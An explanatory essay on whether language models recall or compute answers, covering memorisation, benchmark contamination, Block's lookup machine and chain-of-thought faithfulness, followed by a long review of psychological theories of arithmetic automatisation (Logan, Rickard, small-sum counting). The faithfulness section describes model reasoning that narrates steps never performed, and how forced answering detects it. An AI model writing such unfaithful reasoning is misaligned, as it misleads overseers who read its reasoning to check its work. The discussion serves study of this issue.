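# Does a Language Model Recall or Compute Its Answers? How to Tell, and What It Means for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness

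## What does it mean to recall an answer rather than compute it?

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to answer questions. When such a model answers correctly, it may have recalled an answer it learned during training, or it may have computed the answer from the question. People do both. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, but hardly anyone has memorized 47 × 23, so they work it out in steps, such as adding 47 × 20 = 940 and 47 × 3 = 141 to get 1,081.

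An answer alone doesn't show whether someone recalled or computed it. A child who hasn't learned the times tables can reach 56 by adding up eight sevens, and someone who multiplied 47 by 23 yesterday may just remember 1,081. An observer who sees only their answers can't tell which of them could work out 48 × 23. People who evaluate language models care about the difference partly because a test score is mostly useful for predicting performance on problems outside the test, and a memorised answer is little help in predicting that. They also care because many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning to check what a model is doing. If the model recalled the answer, the reasoning may describe steps it never carried out.

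### Retrieval and computation

A model recalls, or retrieves, an answer when it produces one stored in memory in association with this problem or one very like it. It computes an answer when it derives it from the particulars of the problem through intermediate results, so that the answer changes correctly when the particulars change. In retrieval, "7 × 8" works as little more than a label for the stored answer, whereas computation uses the digits themselves. If the problem changes from 23 × 47 to 23 × 48, computation gives 1,104, while retrieval gives 1,081 again or nothing useful.

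In practice, recall and computation mix. Anyone who works out 47 × 23 on paper recalls 7 × 3 = 21 along the way. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) estimates how much storage each method needs. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits. A table up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and takes 70,000 bits, though this is an undercount, since products that large need about twice the seven bits per entry that Choi allows. Long multiplication needs only the small table and roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, and it works for numbers of any length. Choi says a system memorises if its description grows with the number of answers it can give, and "knows" if its description stays fixed while the number of answers grows without limit. This is a good test of a whole system, but it doesn't show how the system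 got a particular answer, because a person who has mastered long multiplication still recalls 7 × 8.

A model can also memorize things other than answers, so it helps to distinguish four cases. The simplest is a stored answer, as when the line "47 × 23 = 1,081" appeared in the training text and the model repeats it.

A model can also recall a stored answer to a similar problem. Suppose the training text had a puzzle about 23 boxes of 47 pens, and the model gives the same answer, 1,081, for 23 shelves of 47 books. That answer is right because the numbers match, but it would be wrong for 24 shelves. A philosophical paper, *Representation in large language models* (2025), illustrates the idea with an imaginary English–French translator that sorts words by their letter pairs. The translator has no entry for "kitty", but "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so it returns *chaton*,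 the stored translation of "kitten". Some critics of language models think the models work roughly like this, and call it approximate retrieval.

A model can instead apply a stored method to new numbers, such as long multiplication learned in training. Finally, it can find a method on the spot. For example, someone who doesn't know a procedure for multiplying 47 by 23 might notice that both numbers are 12 away from 35, so the product is 35² − 12², or 1,225 − 144 = 1,081.

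Both kinds of stored answer count as retrieval, and both kinds of method count as computation, even though a stored method also comes from memory. People often blur this distinction when they say a model "got that from its training data." A model can learn both a specific product and the method of long multiplication from its training data, but only the method works on new numbers.

There is some direct evidence that stored answers and stored methods leave different traces. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced two Cohere models' responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the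 mathematical questions it almost never did, even when the answer existed elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the response to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence responses to the other slope questions, and the top documents often contained a formula or code for the procedure. The influence scores are estimates, and the mathematics was easy for the models (the researchers picked tasks that they already got at least 80% right). Still, the pattern for the mathematical questions fits a stored method much better than a stored answer.

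Telling a stored method from a newly found one is much harder. The difference-of-squares trick appears in many textbooks, and nobody can list every method in a training set of trillions of words.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. It defines memorisation as reproducing a previously seen stretch of text almost exactly, in a way that survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension uses learned associations that hold up under paraphrase. For example, the link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to answer a multiple-choice question about where Sammy should go to find people. Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the question to the answer, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the system has found so far.

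Memorisation in this scheme is narrower than retrieval, because a model that recalls the product 1,081 when the question is reworded counts as comprehending. Reasoning requires search, so it excludes computations that follow a fixed procedure, such as working out two partial products and adding them. The middle category, comprehension, makes it hard to tell where an answer came from, because it includes both remembered facts and "grokking", in which a network abruptly starts to get unseen cases right long after it has fitted its training examples.

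### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long number usually takes up several tokens. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and a large model has billions of them. Training first adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, then adjusts them further towards responses that the developers reward. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

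To produce a token, the program runs the input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer below. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the result. The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

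The work behind an answer can therefore happen in three places: in training, within a forward pass, and across the written tokens.

A model stores 1,081, or the method of long multiplication, in its weights during training, and the weights can hold only so much. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorized, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure also holds at 8 billion, a model of that size can store about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas one recent model of that size was trained on some 7 terabytes of text. All the products of two four-digit numbers would fit easily. The products of two five-digit numbers would need around 16 gigabytes, so a model that gets them right throughout that range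 can't be looking them up in a plain table. It would have to compress the table so much that the result would be a method of multiplying.

Within a forward pass, the model can do some silent computation, meaning computation that never appears in the text. Its depth is limited because the number of layers is fixed. Nwadike and colleagues use theoretical results about transformers, the design behind most current language models, to argue that a single pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations but not, in general, a search whose length depends on what it finds.

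Writing lifts that limit because once "940" is written, the next pass can use it as input. In an idealised analysis that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a transformer allowed to write *t* tokens can reproduce any *t*-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Choi makes the same point with a man who can only add single digits but has paper. He can multiply numbers of any length by repeatedly applying one small rule to what he has already written.

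When a model writes ten lines of reasoning and then a correct answer, the answer may depend entirely on those lines, or it may already have been available in the first forward pass, before the model wrote any of them.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test problems or their answers are in a model's training data. It is usually how a test of computation becomes a test of recall, and it comes in degrees. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish dataset contamination, where the training data contains the test items or near-copies of them, from task contamination, where the model has trained on many other examples of the same task. In their example, a model trained on 10,000 school mathematics problems of one type may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve the next one, whereas a model trained on three may have to work out the fourth.

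Exact copies of test items are easier to find in training data than semantic duplicates, which are worded differently but whose solutions are enough to solve the test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of a set of competitive programming problems from CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, and the Olmo team has since removed those copies.

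A model trained on semantic duplicates of test problems may learn more than their answers. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test built on short mysteries and similar puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about the same on the other half, which the model had not trained on. Recall of particular answers can't explain the second gain. Accuracy on a related detective-story test stayed flat, which suggests that the model had not improved at solving mysteries in general, though this evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test to begin with. The model most likely learned a narrow method that fits the way MuSR sets its problems. By the definitions above, using such a method is computation, though success with it predicts little about performance outside the benchmark.

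A model can also piece a memory together from several partly overlapping passages. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes work on this "mosaic memory". An evaluator who searches the training data for a single matching source may find none and wrongly conclude that the model computed the answer.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no run of correct answers, however long, could settle whether a machine recalls or computes them. The number of sentence sequences that a typist could produce in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers who list every sequence that reads as a sensible conversation and record the list on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.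 After the interrogator replies, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with those three sentences. For an hour it responds as sensibly as a person would. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand.

Philosophers still dispute Block's attack on the view that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami objected that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence. An evaluator needs only the weaker conclusion, which is hard to deny, that two systems can give identical answers to every question on a finite test while one looks them up and the other works them out. *Representation in large language models* makes the general point that a lookup table can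 reproduce any finite function.

Block's table would be too big to build. He calculated that it would need about 10^1500 conversations for a one-hour test, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber considered what physics would allow in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He concluded that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most, as he summarised in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

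Shieber's reply is the relevant one for actual language models. It rules out pure lookup as an account of open-ended conversation, because Block's machine is physically impossible for even an hour of talk. It doesn't rule out lookup on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of a few hundred or a few thousand questions. At the rate that Morris and colleagues measured, a thousand answers of 100 bits each would take up about 28,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

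Correct answers on a fixed list can't show whether a system recalls or computes them, but other kinds of evidence can. The most direct test is to ask for answers that aren't on the list. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. *Representation in large language models* describes an experiment with Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. They withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, and the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner reviewed much of this kind of evidence and concluded, with qualifications, that language models are more than approximate lookup tables.

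A model that can compute answers may still recall a particular one, so findings about models in general don't show how it produced that answer. An evaluator can look at how much processing the answer took, an approach that comes from psychology, where Gordon Logan's theory treats skilled arithmetic as a race between calculating and remembering. The evaluator can also choose a problem where the remembered answer is wrong and check whether the model gives it. With access to the model's internals, the evaluator can look for intermediate results, such as 940 and 141 when the problem is 47 × 23.

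### Three senses of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) points out that the word covers three different questions.

Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is fixed. Parekh and Goyal measure this by forced answering. They cut the chain of thought after each step and instruct the model to answer immediately. The commitment point is the earliest step at which the model gives the correct answer, and they count everything after it as theatre. For a chain of *T* steps with the commitment point at step *c*, the theatrical share is (*T* − *c*)/(*T* − 1), so a ten-step chain with its commitment point at step four has a theatrical share of two thirds. The measure is strict because it counts a later step that checks the result as theatre, even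 though the check might have caught a mistake.

A chain of thought is logically faithful if its written steps entail the answer. If a model writes that 47 × 20 is 940, that 47 × 3 is 131, and that the total is therefore 1,081, the answer is correct but does not follow from the steps, which add up to 1,071. A chain of thought is causally faithful if its steps produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "faithfulness" for roughly this causal sense and call the soundness of the steps "validity". To test for faithfulness, they propose changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes.

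These properties can vary independently. A model that memorized the product 1,081 from a contaminated training set can still write out a correct multiplication, and that chain of thought would pass any check of its logic while contributing nothing to the answer. Forced answering would reveal this, because the model would give 1,081 before writing the first partial product. But it would also answer early if it had multiplied the numbers within a forward pass. An early answer is therefore evidence that the written steps were not needed, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the product or computed it.

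## How did psychologists explain the shift from calculating to remembering?

Children first add small numbers by counting. To find 4 + 3, a child says "five, six, seven", which is slow but works as long as she doesn't lose count. A few years later she just knows that the answer is 7. Psychologists call this automatic because it is fast, takes little effort and leaves her free to think about something else. In the 1980s they usually explained it by saying that a new task takes up much of a person's limited attention, and that practice gradually lowers the demand until the task needs hardly any. Critics complained that this didn't explain how practice lowers the demand.

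Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued instead that the child stops calculating and starts remembering. She begins with an algorithm, a general step-by-step procedure such as counting. Each time she solves a problem, she also stores a memory of the problem and its answer, and eventually she has enough memories to answer from. Her counting doesn't have to improve for this to happen, and she can still count, as adults can, though she has little reason to.

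### The race between the algorithm and memory

The theory makes three assumptions. One, obligatory encoding, is that paying attention to a problem is enough to store it in memory, whether or not the person is trying to learn. She may store it badly, for instance if she is doing something else at the same time. Logan supports this assumption with studies of incidental learning, in which people who weren't trying to learn usually remembered nearly as well as people who were.

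Another assumption is obligatory retrieval, which means that attending to a problem calls up whatever the person has associated with it before, whether or not they want it to. The best-known evidence is the Stroop effect: people take longer to name the colour of red ink when it spells the word BLUE, because they can't help retrieving what the word means.

Finally, the theory assumes that each encounter with a problem leaves its own memory trace, called an instance. Someone who has answered 4 + 3 fifty times has fifty memories of it, whereas rival theories held that she has a single memory that has grown stronger. To test this, Logan had some participants alternate between judging whether strings of letters were words and judging whether the same strings could be pronounced. They gained less speed from repetition than participants who only judged whether the strings were words, but they were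 just as good at estimating how often they had seen each string. If the two kinds of response had cancelled each other out in a single measure of strength, their estimates should have suffered too. Logan conceded that a theory with both strengths and separate traces could also explain the result.

When a familiar problem comes up, the algorithm and all the stored instances start at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Practice adds instances without making the algorithm or any single instance faster. The more instances there are, the more likely it is that one of them is quick, just as the lowest of ten dice rolls is usually lower than the lowest of two.

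The arithmetic is simplest if finishing times follow an exponential distribution. A process with rate *w* then takes 1/*w* on average, and the chance that it is still running after time *t* is e^(−*wt*). The chance that all of *n* independent instances are still running is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or e^(−*nwt*). So the fastest of *n* instances behaves like a single process that is *n* times as fast. If the algorithm has rate *w*ₐ and each instance has rate *w*ₘ, then:

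- expected response time = 1/(*w*ₐ + *n w*ₘ)
- chance that the algorithm wins = *w*ₐ/(*w*ₐ + *n w*ₘ)

Suppose that, on average, the algorithm takes 1,000 ms and retrieving any one instance takes 2,000 ms, which is slower than calculating. With ten instances, the rates add up to 1/1,000 + 10/2,000 = 6/1,000 per millisecond. The expected time is then about 167 ms, and the algorithm finishes first one time in six.

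| Stored instances | Expected time | Races the algorithm wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ms | 100% |
| 1 | 667 ms | 67% |
| 2 | 500 ms | 50% |
| 10 | 167 ms | 17% |
| 30 | 63 ms | 6% |

Nobody can read a problem and press a key in 63 ms, so a realistic model adds a fixed time for seeing the problem and responding. The gains also shrink with practice. The first two instances save 500 ms, while the twenty after the tenth save about 100 ms.

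### The power law of practice

Diminishing gains of this kind turn up in almost everything people practise, from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Psychologists describe them with the power law of practice:

RT = *a* + *bN*^(−*c*)

RT is the response time and *N* is the number of practice trials. *a* is the time that practice cannot remove, *b* is the time that it can, and *c* is the rate of learning. If *a* is 500 ms, *b* is 3,500 ms and *c* is 0.5, the first trial takes 4,000 ms, the fourth 2,250 ms and the sixteenth 1,375 ms, because the removable part halves each time the number of trials quadruples. Plotting RT − *a* against *N* on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −*c*, which makes departures from the law easy to see.

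By 1988 the power law was so well established that psychologists rejected any theory of skill that couldn't produce it. Logan's race produces it with no change in the underlying processes. In the exponential version, the time for memory alone falls as 1/*n*, so *c* is exactly 1, and the standard deviation always equals the mean. Real data rarely look like that, so Logan used the Weibull distribution, which generalizes the exponential by adding a shape parameter, *k*. The fastest of *n* instances then has the same distribution of times as a single instance, with every time multiplied by *n*^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 2, quadrupling the number of instances halves every time. He also proved that the fastest of many samples behaves this way for a broad class of starting distributions, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the Weibull.

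The whole distribution shrinks by a single factor, so the standard deviation must fall with the same exponent *c* as the mean. This prediction was new, since other theories of skill gave no exact account of variability.

The algorithm complicates the mathematics early in practice because its times come from a different distribution than memory retrieval times. To see how much this mattered, Logan simulated races between algorithms averaging 350 to 450 ms and memories averaging 400 or 500 ms. The power law still fitted very well. Averaged over all the conditions, memory won 79% of races after 16 presentations of a problem and 84% after 32. Memory won much more often when retrieval was faster, with 90% and 93% for the 400 ms memories and 68% and 76% for the 500 ms memories.

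His first experiments with people asked them to decide whether four letters spelled an English word, which takes well under a second. In one, 24 people saw the same ten words and ten non-words 16 times each, along with new strings throughout. They became much faster on the repeated strings and only slightly faster on the new ones. A single exponent fitted the means and standard deviations of the response times almost as well as two separate exponents.

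### Alphabet arithmetic

Deciding whether something is a word doesn't involve visible steps, so Logan also needed a task that people clearly start out calculating. Adults already know their sums, so he used letters. In alphabet arithmetic, participants judge whether an equation such as E + 5 = J is true. At first they count through the alphabet (F, G, H, I, J) and compare the letter they reach with the one shown. Each extra count adds 400 to 500 ms. The time added per unit of problem size is called the size slope, and a steep slope suggests that people are working step by step.

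The participants trained on ten letters from one part of the alphabet, either A to J or K to T. Each letter appeared with each of the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one true and one false equation, making 80 problems. Over twelve sessions they saw every problem 72 times, for a total of nearly 6,000 trials. Average response times started as high as 4,285 ms and fell as low as 816 ms, and by the end the slope was close to zero. In a thirteenth session they switched to the ten letters they hadn't trained on and slowed down sharply. The slope went back up to about 400 ms per count because they were counting again.

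If practice had mainly made counting more efficient, the new letters should have benefited too, so the result favours memory for particular problems. The power law also fit the data well, with means and standard deviations falling together for the numbers 2, 3 and 4.

A single curve fitted the data badly for problems that involved adding 5, where learning suddenly sped up after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried the task himself, remembering G + 5 = L by his initials. He fitted separate curves to the trials before and after the change, which roughly halved the error of the fit. This is reasonable, but it gives up the strict version of the theory, in which the memory process never changes.

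The slope also depends on the fives. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, the full report of the experiment, Logan and Klapp (1991) found that the slope fell from 486 ms per step in the first session to 45 ms in the last. These participants took longer than that to recite the alphabet, about 115 ms per letter. But Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer of training in alphabet arithmetic*, point out that the final slope was about 120 ms without the fives. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, describe a later argument that only a minority of people memorise in this task, and only the largest problems. That argument is part of a continuing dispute over whether skilled adults remember sums or count very fast.

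Other experiments by Logan and Klapp support the memory explanation without relying on the final slope. People who learned six alphabet facts by rote became as automatic in one session as the others had in twelve. Rote learning gives no practice at counting, so faster counting can't be the reason. Logan and Klapp also compared sets of 6, 12 and 18 facts. The rate of learning depended on how often people saw each fact, not on how many facts they had to learn, as expected if each encounter adds one instance of one problem. This also explains why the original experiment, which had 40 true facts, took so long.

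They also tested new problems made from practised letters, such as a familiar letter with an unfamiliar number. The slope for these was about as steep as for problems with entirely new letters, so knowing one fact about a letter didn't help people with other problems using that letter.

Practice does transfer, however, while people are still counting. Campbell and colleagues gave participants only six rounds of practice and had them say the answers aloud. Someone who had practised B + 5, which means counting through C, D, E, F and G, was then faster at B + 3, which uses the first part of the same run. In a second experiment, the benefit extended to problems that started from a new letter inside a practised run, such as D + 2 after C + 3. Calculating a problem strengthens its steps, which helps with other problems that share them. This doesn't fit the strict instance theory, in which the algorithm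 never improves. Transfer also helps show whether people are counting or remembering, because the same task produced transfer when people were counting and very little after they had switched to memory.

### Does the person run both or choose one?

In Logan's race model, the algorithm and memory retrieval both run on every trial. The main alternative is a mixture model, in which the person uses one or the other on each trial and practice changes how often she uses memory.

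The two models predict different average times. In the example above, the algorithm alone averages 1,000 ms and the fastest of ten instances averages 200 ms. If the two race, the average falls to 167 ms, faster than either alone, because the algorithm can finish first when memory is slow. A person who instead chose memory five times out of six and the algorithm otherwise would average about 333 ms. Choosing one process each time, without racing, can never be faster on average than the faster process alone.

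The mixture and race accounts differ even more on variability. Suppose that counting takes 3,000 ms with a standard deviation of 500, and remembering takes 1,000 ms with a standard deviation of 200. If a person counts on half the trials and remembers on the other half, her times fall into two clumps, and the overall standard deviation is about 1,070 ms, roughly twice what it was when she only counted. A mixture can therefore make response times more variable in the middle of practice, whereas the race account predicts that they become steadily less variable.

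Brian Compton and Logan compared the two models in 1991, using the variability of response times in alphabet arithmetic and participants' reports of what they had done. Participants said that they had counted on 20% of trials, remembered on 56%, and done both at the same time on 24%. The "both" reports came mostly in the middle of the transition, and response times on those trials fell between those for counting and remembering. Participants seem to have noticed the race between counting and remembering.

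The reports became less convincing in a follow-up, where Compton and Logan also let participants say, for instance, that they had tried to remember and then counted, or had counted first and then remembered. Reports of doing both at once fell to 9%, and about half of the participants never made one. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, suggested that in the first experiment people had chosen "both" whenever they weren't sure what they had done. That seems plausible, since most of the options they chose instead in the follow-up describe using one strategy after the other.

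### Rickard's one strategy at a time

Rickard argued that people can't calculate an answer and retrieve it from memory at the same time, so the two can't race. In his view, each step of an algorithm is itself a retrieval. Someone who works out 17 − 4 on the way to an answer remembers that it is 13. If people can complete only one retrieval at a time, they can't retrieve 13 and the final answer together. Rickard cited experiments by Harold Pashler and others in which people couldn't choose responses to two very simple tasks at once, even when one response was spoken and the other was a key press.

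In the component power laws theory, a problem activates both the first step of the algorithm and the stored answer. The two compete until the stronger suppresses the other, so the person uses only one strategy. Practice strengthens a single general memory of each problem instead of adding a new memory each time. Each strategy speeds up along its own power curve, and the overall average response time is a mixture of the two.

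To test this, Rickard invented an operation that no one could already have memorised. To solve 4 # 17, you subtract the first number from the second (17 − 4 = 13), add 1 (14), and add the result to the second number (14 + 17 = 31). Participants practised twelve problems, some with the answer missing and some with the second number missing, as in 4 # __ = 31. They went through the set 90 times over five sessions. On a third of the trials, they reported afterwards whether they had used the algorithm, retrieved the answer directly, or done something else.

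Eighteen participants moved from using the algorithm to retrieving answers from memory, and by about the 60th exposure they reported retrieval on nearly every trial. The change was often abrupt. For 41% of the problems, a participant reported using the algorithm up to a certain point and retrieval every time after it. Very few people reported using any other method.

A single power curve didn't fit the overall times well. The average time at first follows the slow algorithm, then drops steeply as participants switch to memory on one problem after another, and finally levels off along the faster retrieval curve. On logarithmic axes this produces a bend, where a power law would give a straight line. The standard deviations showed an even larger bend than the means. In 16 of the 18 participants, they also fell with a smaller exponent than the means, although the instance theory predicts equal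 exponents.

Rickard then separated the trials by strategy. He used participants' reports where he had them, and estimated the strategy on the other trials from when each participant had switched from calculating to remembering on each problem. Within each strategy, the bend disappeared and the power law held. Both theories accounted for 94% of the variation, though his had nine adjustable numbers and the instance theory had five. Better evidence for his theory is that only the instance theory's prediction errors followed a pattern.

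One more participant never switched. He reported using the algorithm almost throughout, and his times followed a smooth power curve with no bend. He was one of the fastest at the start and the slowest of all nineteen at the end. This is a single case, but his slow final times support his account. His times also show that an algorithm can speed up a great deal with practice, which the strict instance theory rules out.

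The learning was as specific as in alphabet arithmetic. On a final test, participants made errors on 2.4% of the problems they had practised, 28% of new ones, and 25% of practised problems rewritten to give the answer and leave out one of the other numbers. Someone who had practised 4 # 17 = __ and could answer 31 from memory usually went back to calculating when she saw 4 # __ = 31, because she had only learned to get from the question to the answer.

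Rickard's second experiment repeated alphabet arithmetic with the numbers 3, 5 and 7. Participants reported retrieval on 79% to 80% of trials for all three, and once they were remembering, they answered all three equally fast. If memory raced against the whole count, as the instance theory holds, it should have taken over sooner for the sevens, because counting seven letters takes longer. Rickard's theory predicts no difference, since the stored answer competes only with the first step of the count, which is no harder for a seven than for a three. His theory also fitted the times slightly better, with ten adjustable parameters against the instance theory's fifteen.

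These results make a strict race unlikely in tasks like these, and the equal timing of the switch is especially hard to explain with one. But most of the analysis depends on people reporting their strategies correctly. Rickard also accepted that he couldn't exclude a version of the instance theory in which people move to better memories partway through, as Logan had proposed for the fives, though he noted that nobody had fitted such a version to data.

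### Three signatures of remembering

Both theories say that practised people end up answering from memory, whether they run calculation and recall at the same time and use whichever finishes first, or choose between them. Both also give an evaluator the same signs to look for, which are needed because, as Logan admitted, psychologists had no agreed criterion for deciding whether an answer came from memory.

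One sign of the shift is that the size slope, the increase in response time with problem size, flattens. Counting seven letters takes more steps than counting three, but remembering the answer takes one step either way. In Logan's simulations, a 97 ms gap between slow and fast algorithms shrank to 15 ms by the 32nd presentation, only because memory usually produced the answer first. A slope can also become shallower because the algorithm has sped up. In Rickard's first experiment, people who were still calculating went from about 13 seconds per problem to under 4. A shallower slope is therefore weaker evidence of memory than a flat one.

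Item-specific learning is harder to explain in other ways. A person who remembers answers does well on the problems she has practised but calculates the rest, so larger problems take her longer again. The size of the drop can mislead, though, because practice usually improves the algorithm too. At the end of practice, Rickard's participants took about 8 seconds on new problems, much slower than on practised ones but much faster than when they began. The evaluator also has to know which problems the person has seen before. Psychologists can arrange that in a laboratory by inventing an operation, but they can't do it for ordinary sums, and it is just as hard for a language model whose training data nobody outside the developer can search.

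The last sign is a change in what interferes with performance. Reciting numbers aloud should disrupt someone who is counting through the alphabet more than someone who remembers the answer. Psychologists had often found that practised people cope better with a second task, and took this to mean that practice had freed up attention. Logan suspected that they had picked second tasks that disrupt the algorithm, and that a task that burdens memory might interfere more after practice than before. But he also noted that a practised person could switch between calculating and remembering, using whichever one the second task doesn't disrupt, so that neither kind of task would hurt her performance much. The theory is therefore compatible with either more or less interference after practice, depending on the task and on whether the person switches.

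If retrieval is obligatory, meaning that people can't help recalling what they have stored, a remembered answer should come to mind even when it is wrong for the question. Someone who has practised 4 + 3 for years should sometimes be slower to answer 4 × 3 because 7 comes to mind, and should sometimes answer 7.

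## Does a fast answer, or a person's own account, show that the answer was remembered?

Most adults answer 3 + 2 in less than a second, and if you ask them how, they say they just remembered it. Psychologists long took the speed and the report together as good evidence that the answer was retrieved from memory. Since 2013, a group of researchers in Geneva and Lausanne has argued that people solve the smallest sums by counting so fast that they don't notice.

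The dispute is about how to explain a small size slope. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that when adding two numbers, first-graders took about 410 ms longer for each unit of the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. In adults the slope was only 20 ms. Adults count silently at about 150 ms per number, so they concluded that 20 ms was too fast for counting. They suggested that adults retrieve the answer on about 95% of trials and count like children on the rest, which would give an average slope of 0.05 × 410, or about 20 ms. Later psychologists explained the slope in other ways, but nearly all agreed that adults remember small sums.

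### Counting too fast to notice

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, timed 91 adults on the 16 sums that use only the numbers 1 to 4. When the two numbers differed, adults took about 16 ms longer for each extra unit in the first number and 23 ms longer for each extra unit in the second.

The usual memory explanations fit this badly. One is that people get less practice with larger sums. But everyone has had plenty of practice with 2 + 4, and a fifty-fold difference in how common words are changes the time people take to recognise them by only about 15 ms. Another is that problems with the same answer, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, interfere with each other. But the number of problems sharing an answer didn't predict how long people took.

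Barrouillet and Thevenot proposed that adults add by moving along a number sequence stored in memory. To solve 3 + 2, a person would move three steps from the start, then two more, and land on 5. She wouldn't say the numbers to herself, so the speed of silent speech wouldn't limit her. Other research had found that people can run through a newly learned list of words in memory at about 40 ms per word, which makes 20 ms per step plausible for a sequence they have known since childhood.

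Response times rose with both numbers for 44 of the 91 adults, but barely changed for 15 others. These 15 were the fastest, averaging 629 ms against 761 ms for the 44, and they scored higher on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot concluded that the 15 were retrieving answers from memory. That is the natural interpretation, but the response times of someone who counted exceptionally fast would also barely change.

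Barrouillet and Thevenot hadn't asked people how they solved the sums, and using only four different numbers might have encouraged a special strategy. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, addressed both problems. They gave 90 students all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later the students solved the sums again and said after each one how they had done it. The main analysis used 51 students who, by the usual standards, were remembering the answers. They said they had retrieved the answer from memory for every sum of two different numbers up to 4, and for at least 90% of all sums up to 10.

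| Sums the students reported retrieving | Example | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers 4 or less | 2 + 3 | 47 ms |
| A number above 4, plus 1 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 with a number above 4 | 3 + 6 | no reliable slope |
| Ties up to 5 + 5 | 3 + 3 | 8 ms |

The slope was steepest for the sums that children learn first and practise most, where it should be shallowest if people remember the answers. The occasional lapses into slow counting that Groen and Parkman proposed can't explain this either, since people should lapse on 3 + 6 at least as often as on 3 + 2. On the very small sums, the slope was 70 ms for students with low working memory and 29 ms for those with high working memory, but the two groups had similar slopes on the other kinds of sum. This makes sense if the very small sums take several steps and each step is slightly slower for people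 with less working memory.

Uittenhove and colleagues attributed the limit of four to attention, because people can see at a glance how many objects are in front of them only up to about four. They suggested that a person briefly represents each number in the sum as that many separate items and matches each item to the next number in the sequence. This would take a fraction of a second, and the person would be conscious only of the result. They admitted that the details were speculative, and they had no firm explanation for why sums such as 3 + 6, which they thought students retrieved, took about 920 ms, as long as 3 + 4. If they are right, remembering an answer can take longer than counting to it.

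### The case for memory

In a 2018 review, Chen and Campbell argued that a model of pure retrieval predicts the same response times. In Campbell's model, a problem activates its own answer and the answers to related problems, and these compete, which slows retrieval. Larger sums face more competition, so they take longer even without counting.

An experiment by Zbrodoff, which Barrouillet and Thevenot describe, supports the idea that retrieval can produce a slope. She trained people on Logan's alphabet arithmetic. Some problems overlapped, such as M + 2, M + 3 and M + 4, while others had no letters in common. A size slope appeared when the problems overlapped and people practiced some more than others, and Zbrodoff attributed it to retrieval.

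Uittenhove and colleagues' times also fit counting less neatly than the 47 ms average suggests. If people count through both numbers, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long, because both need five steps. Across all 90 students, 1 + 4 took 815 ms and 2 + 3 took 886 ms, a difference of more than one step. The boundary at four is also unclear, because times kept rising past it. The full sample averaged 917 ms for 2 + 4, 976 ms for 2 + 5 and 1,025 ms for 2 + 6, although some of those students said they had counted.

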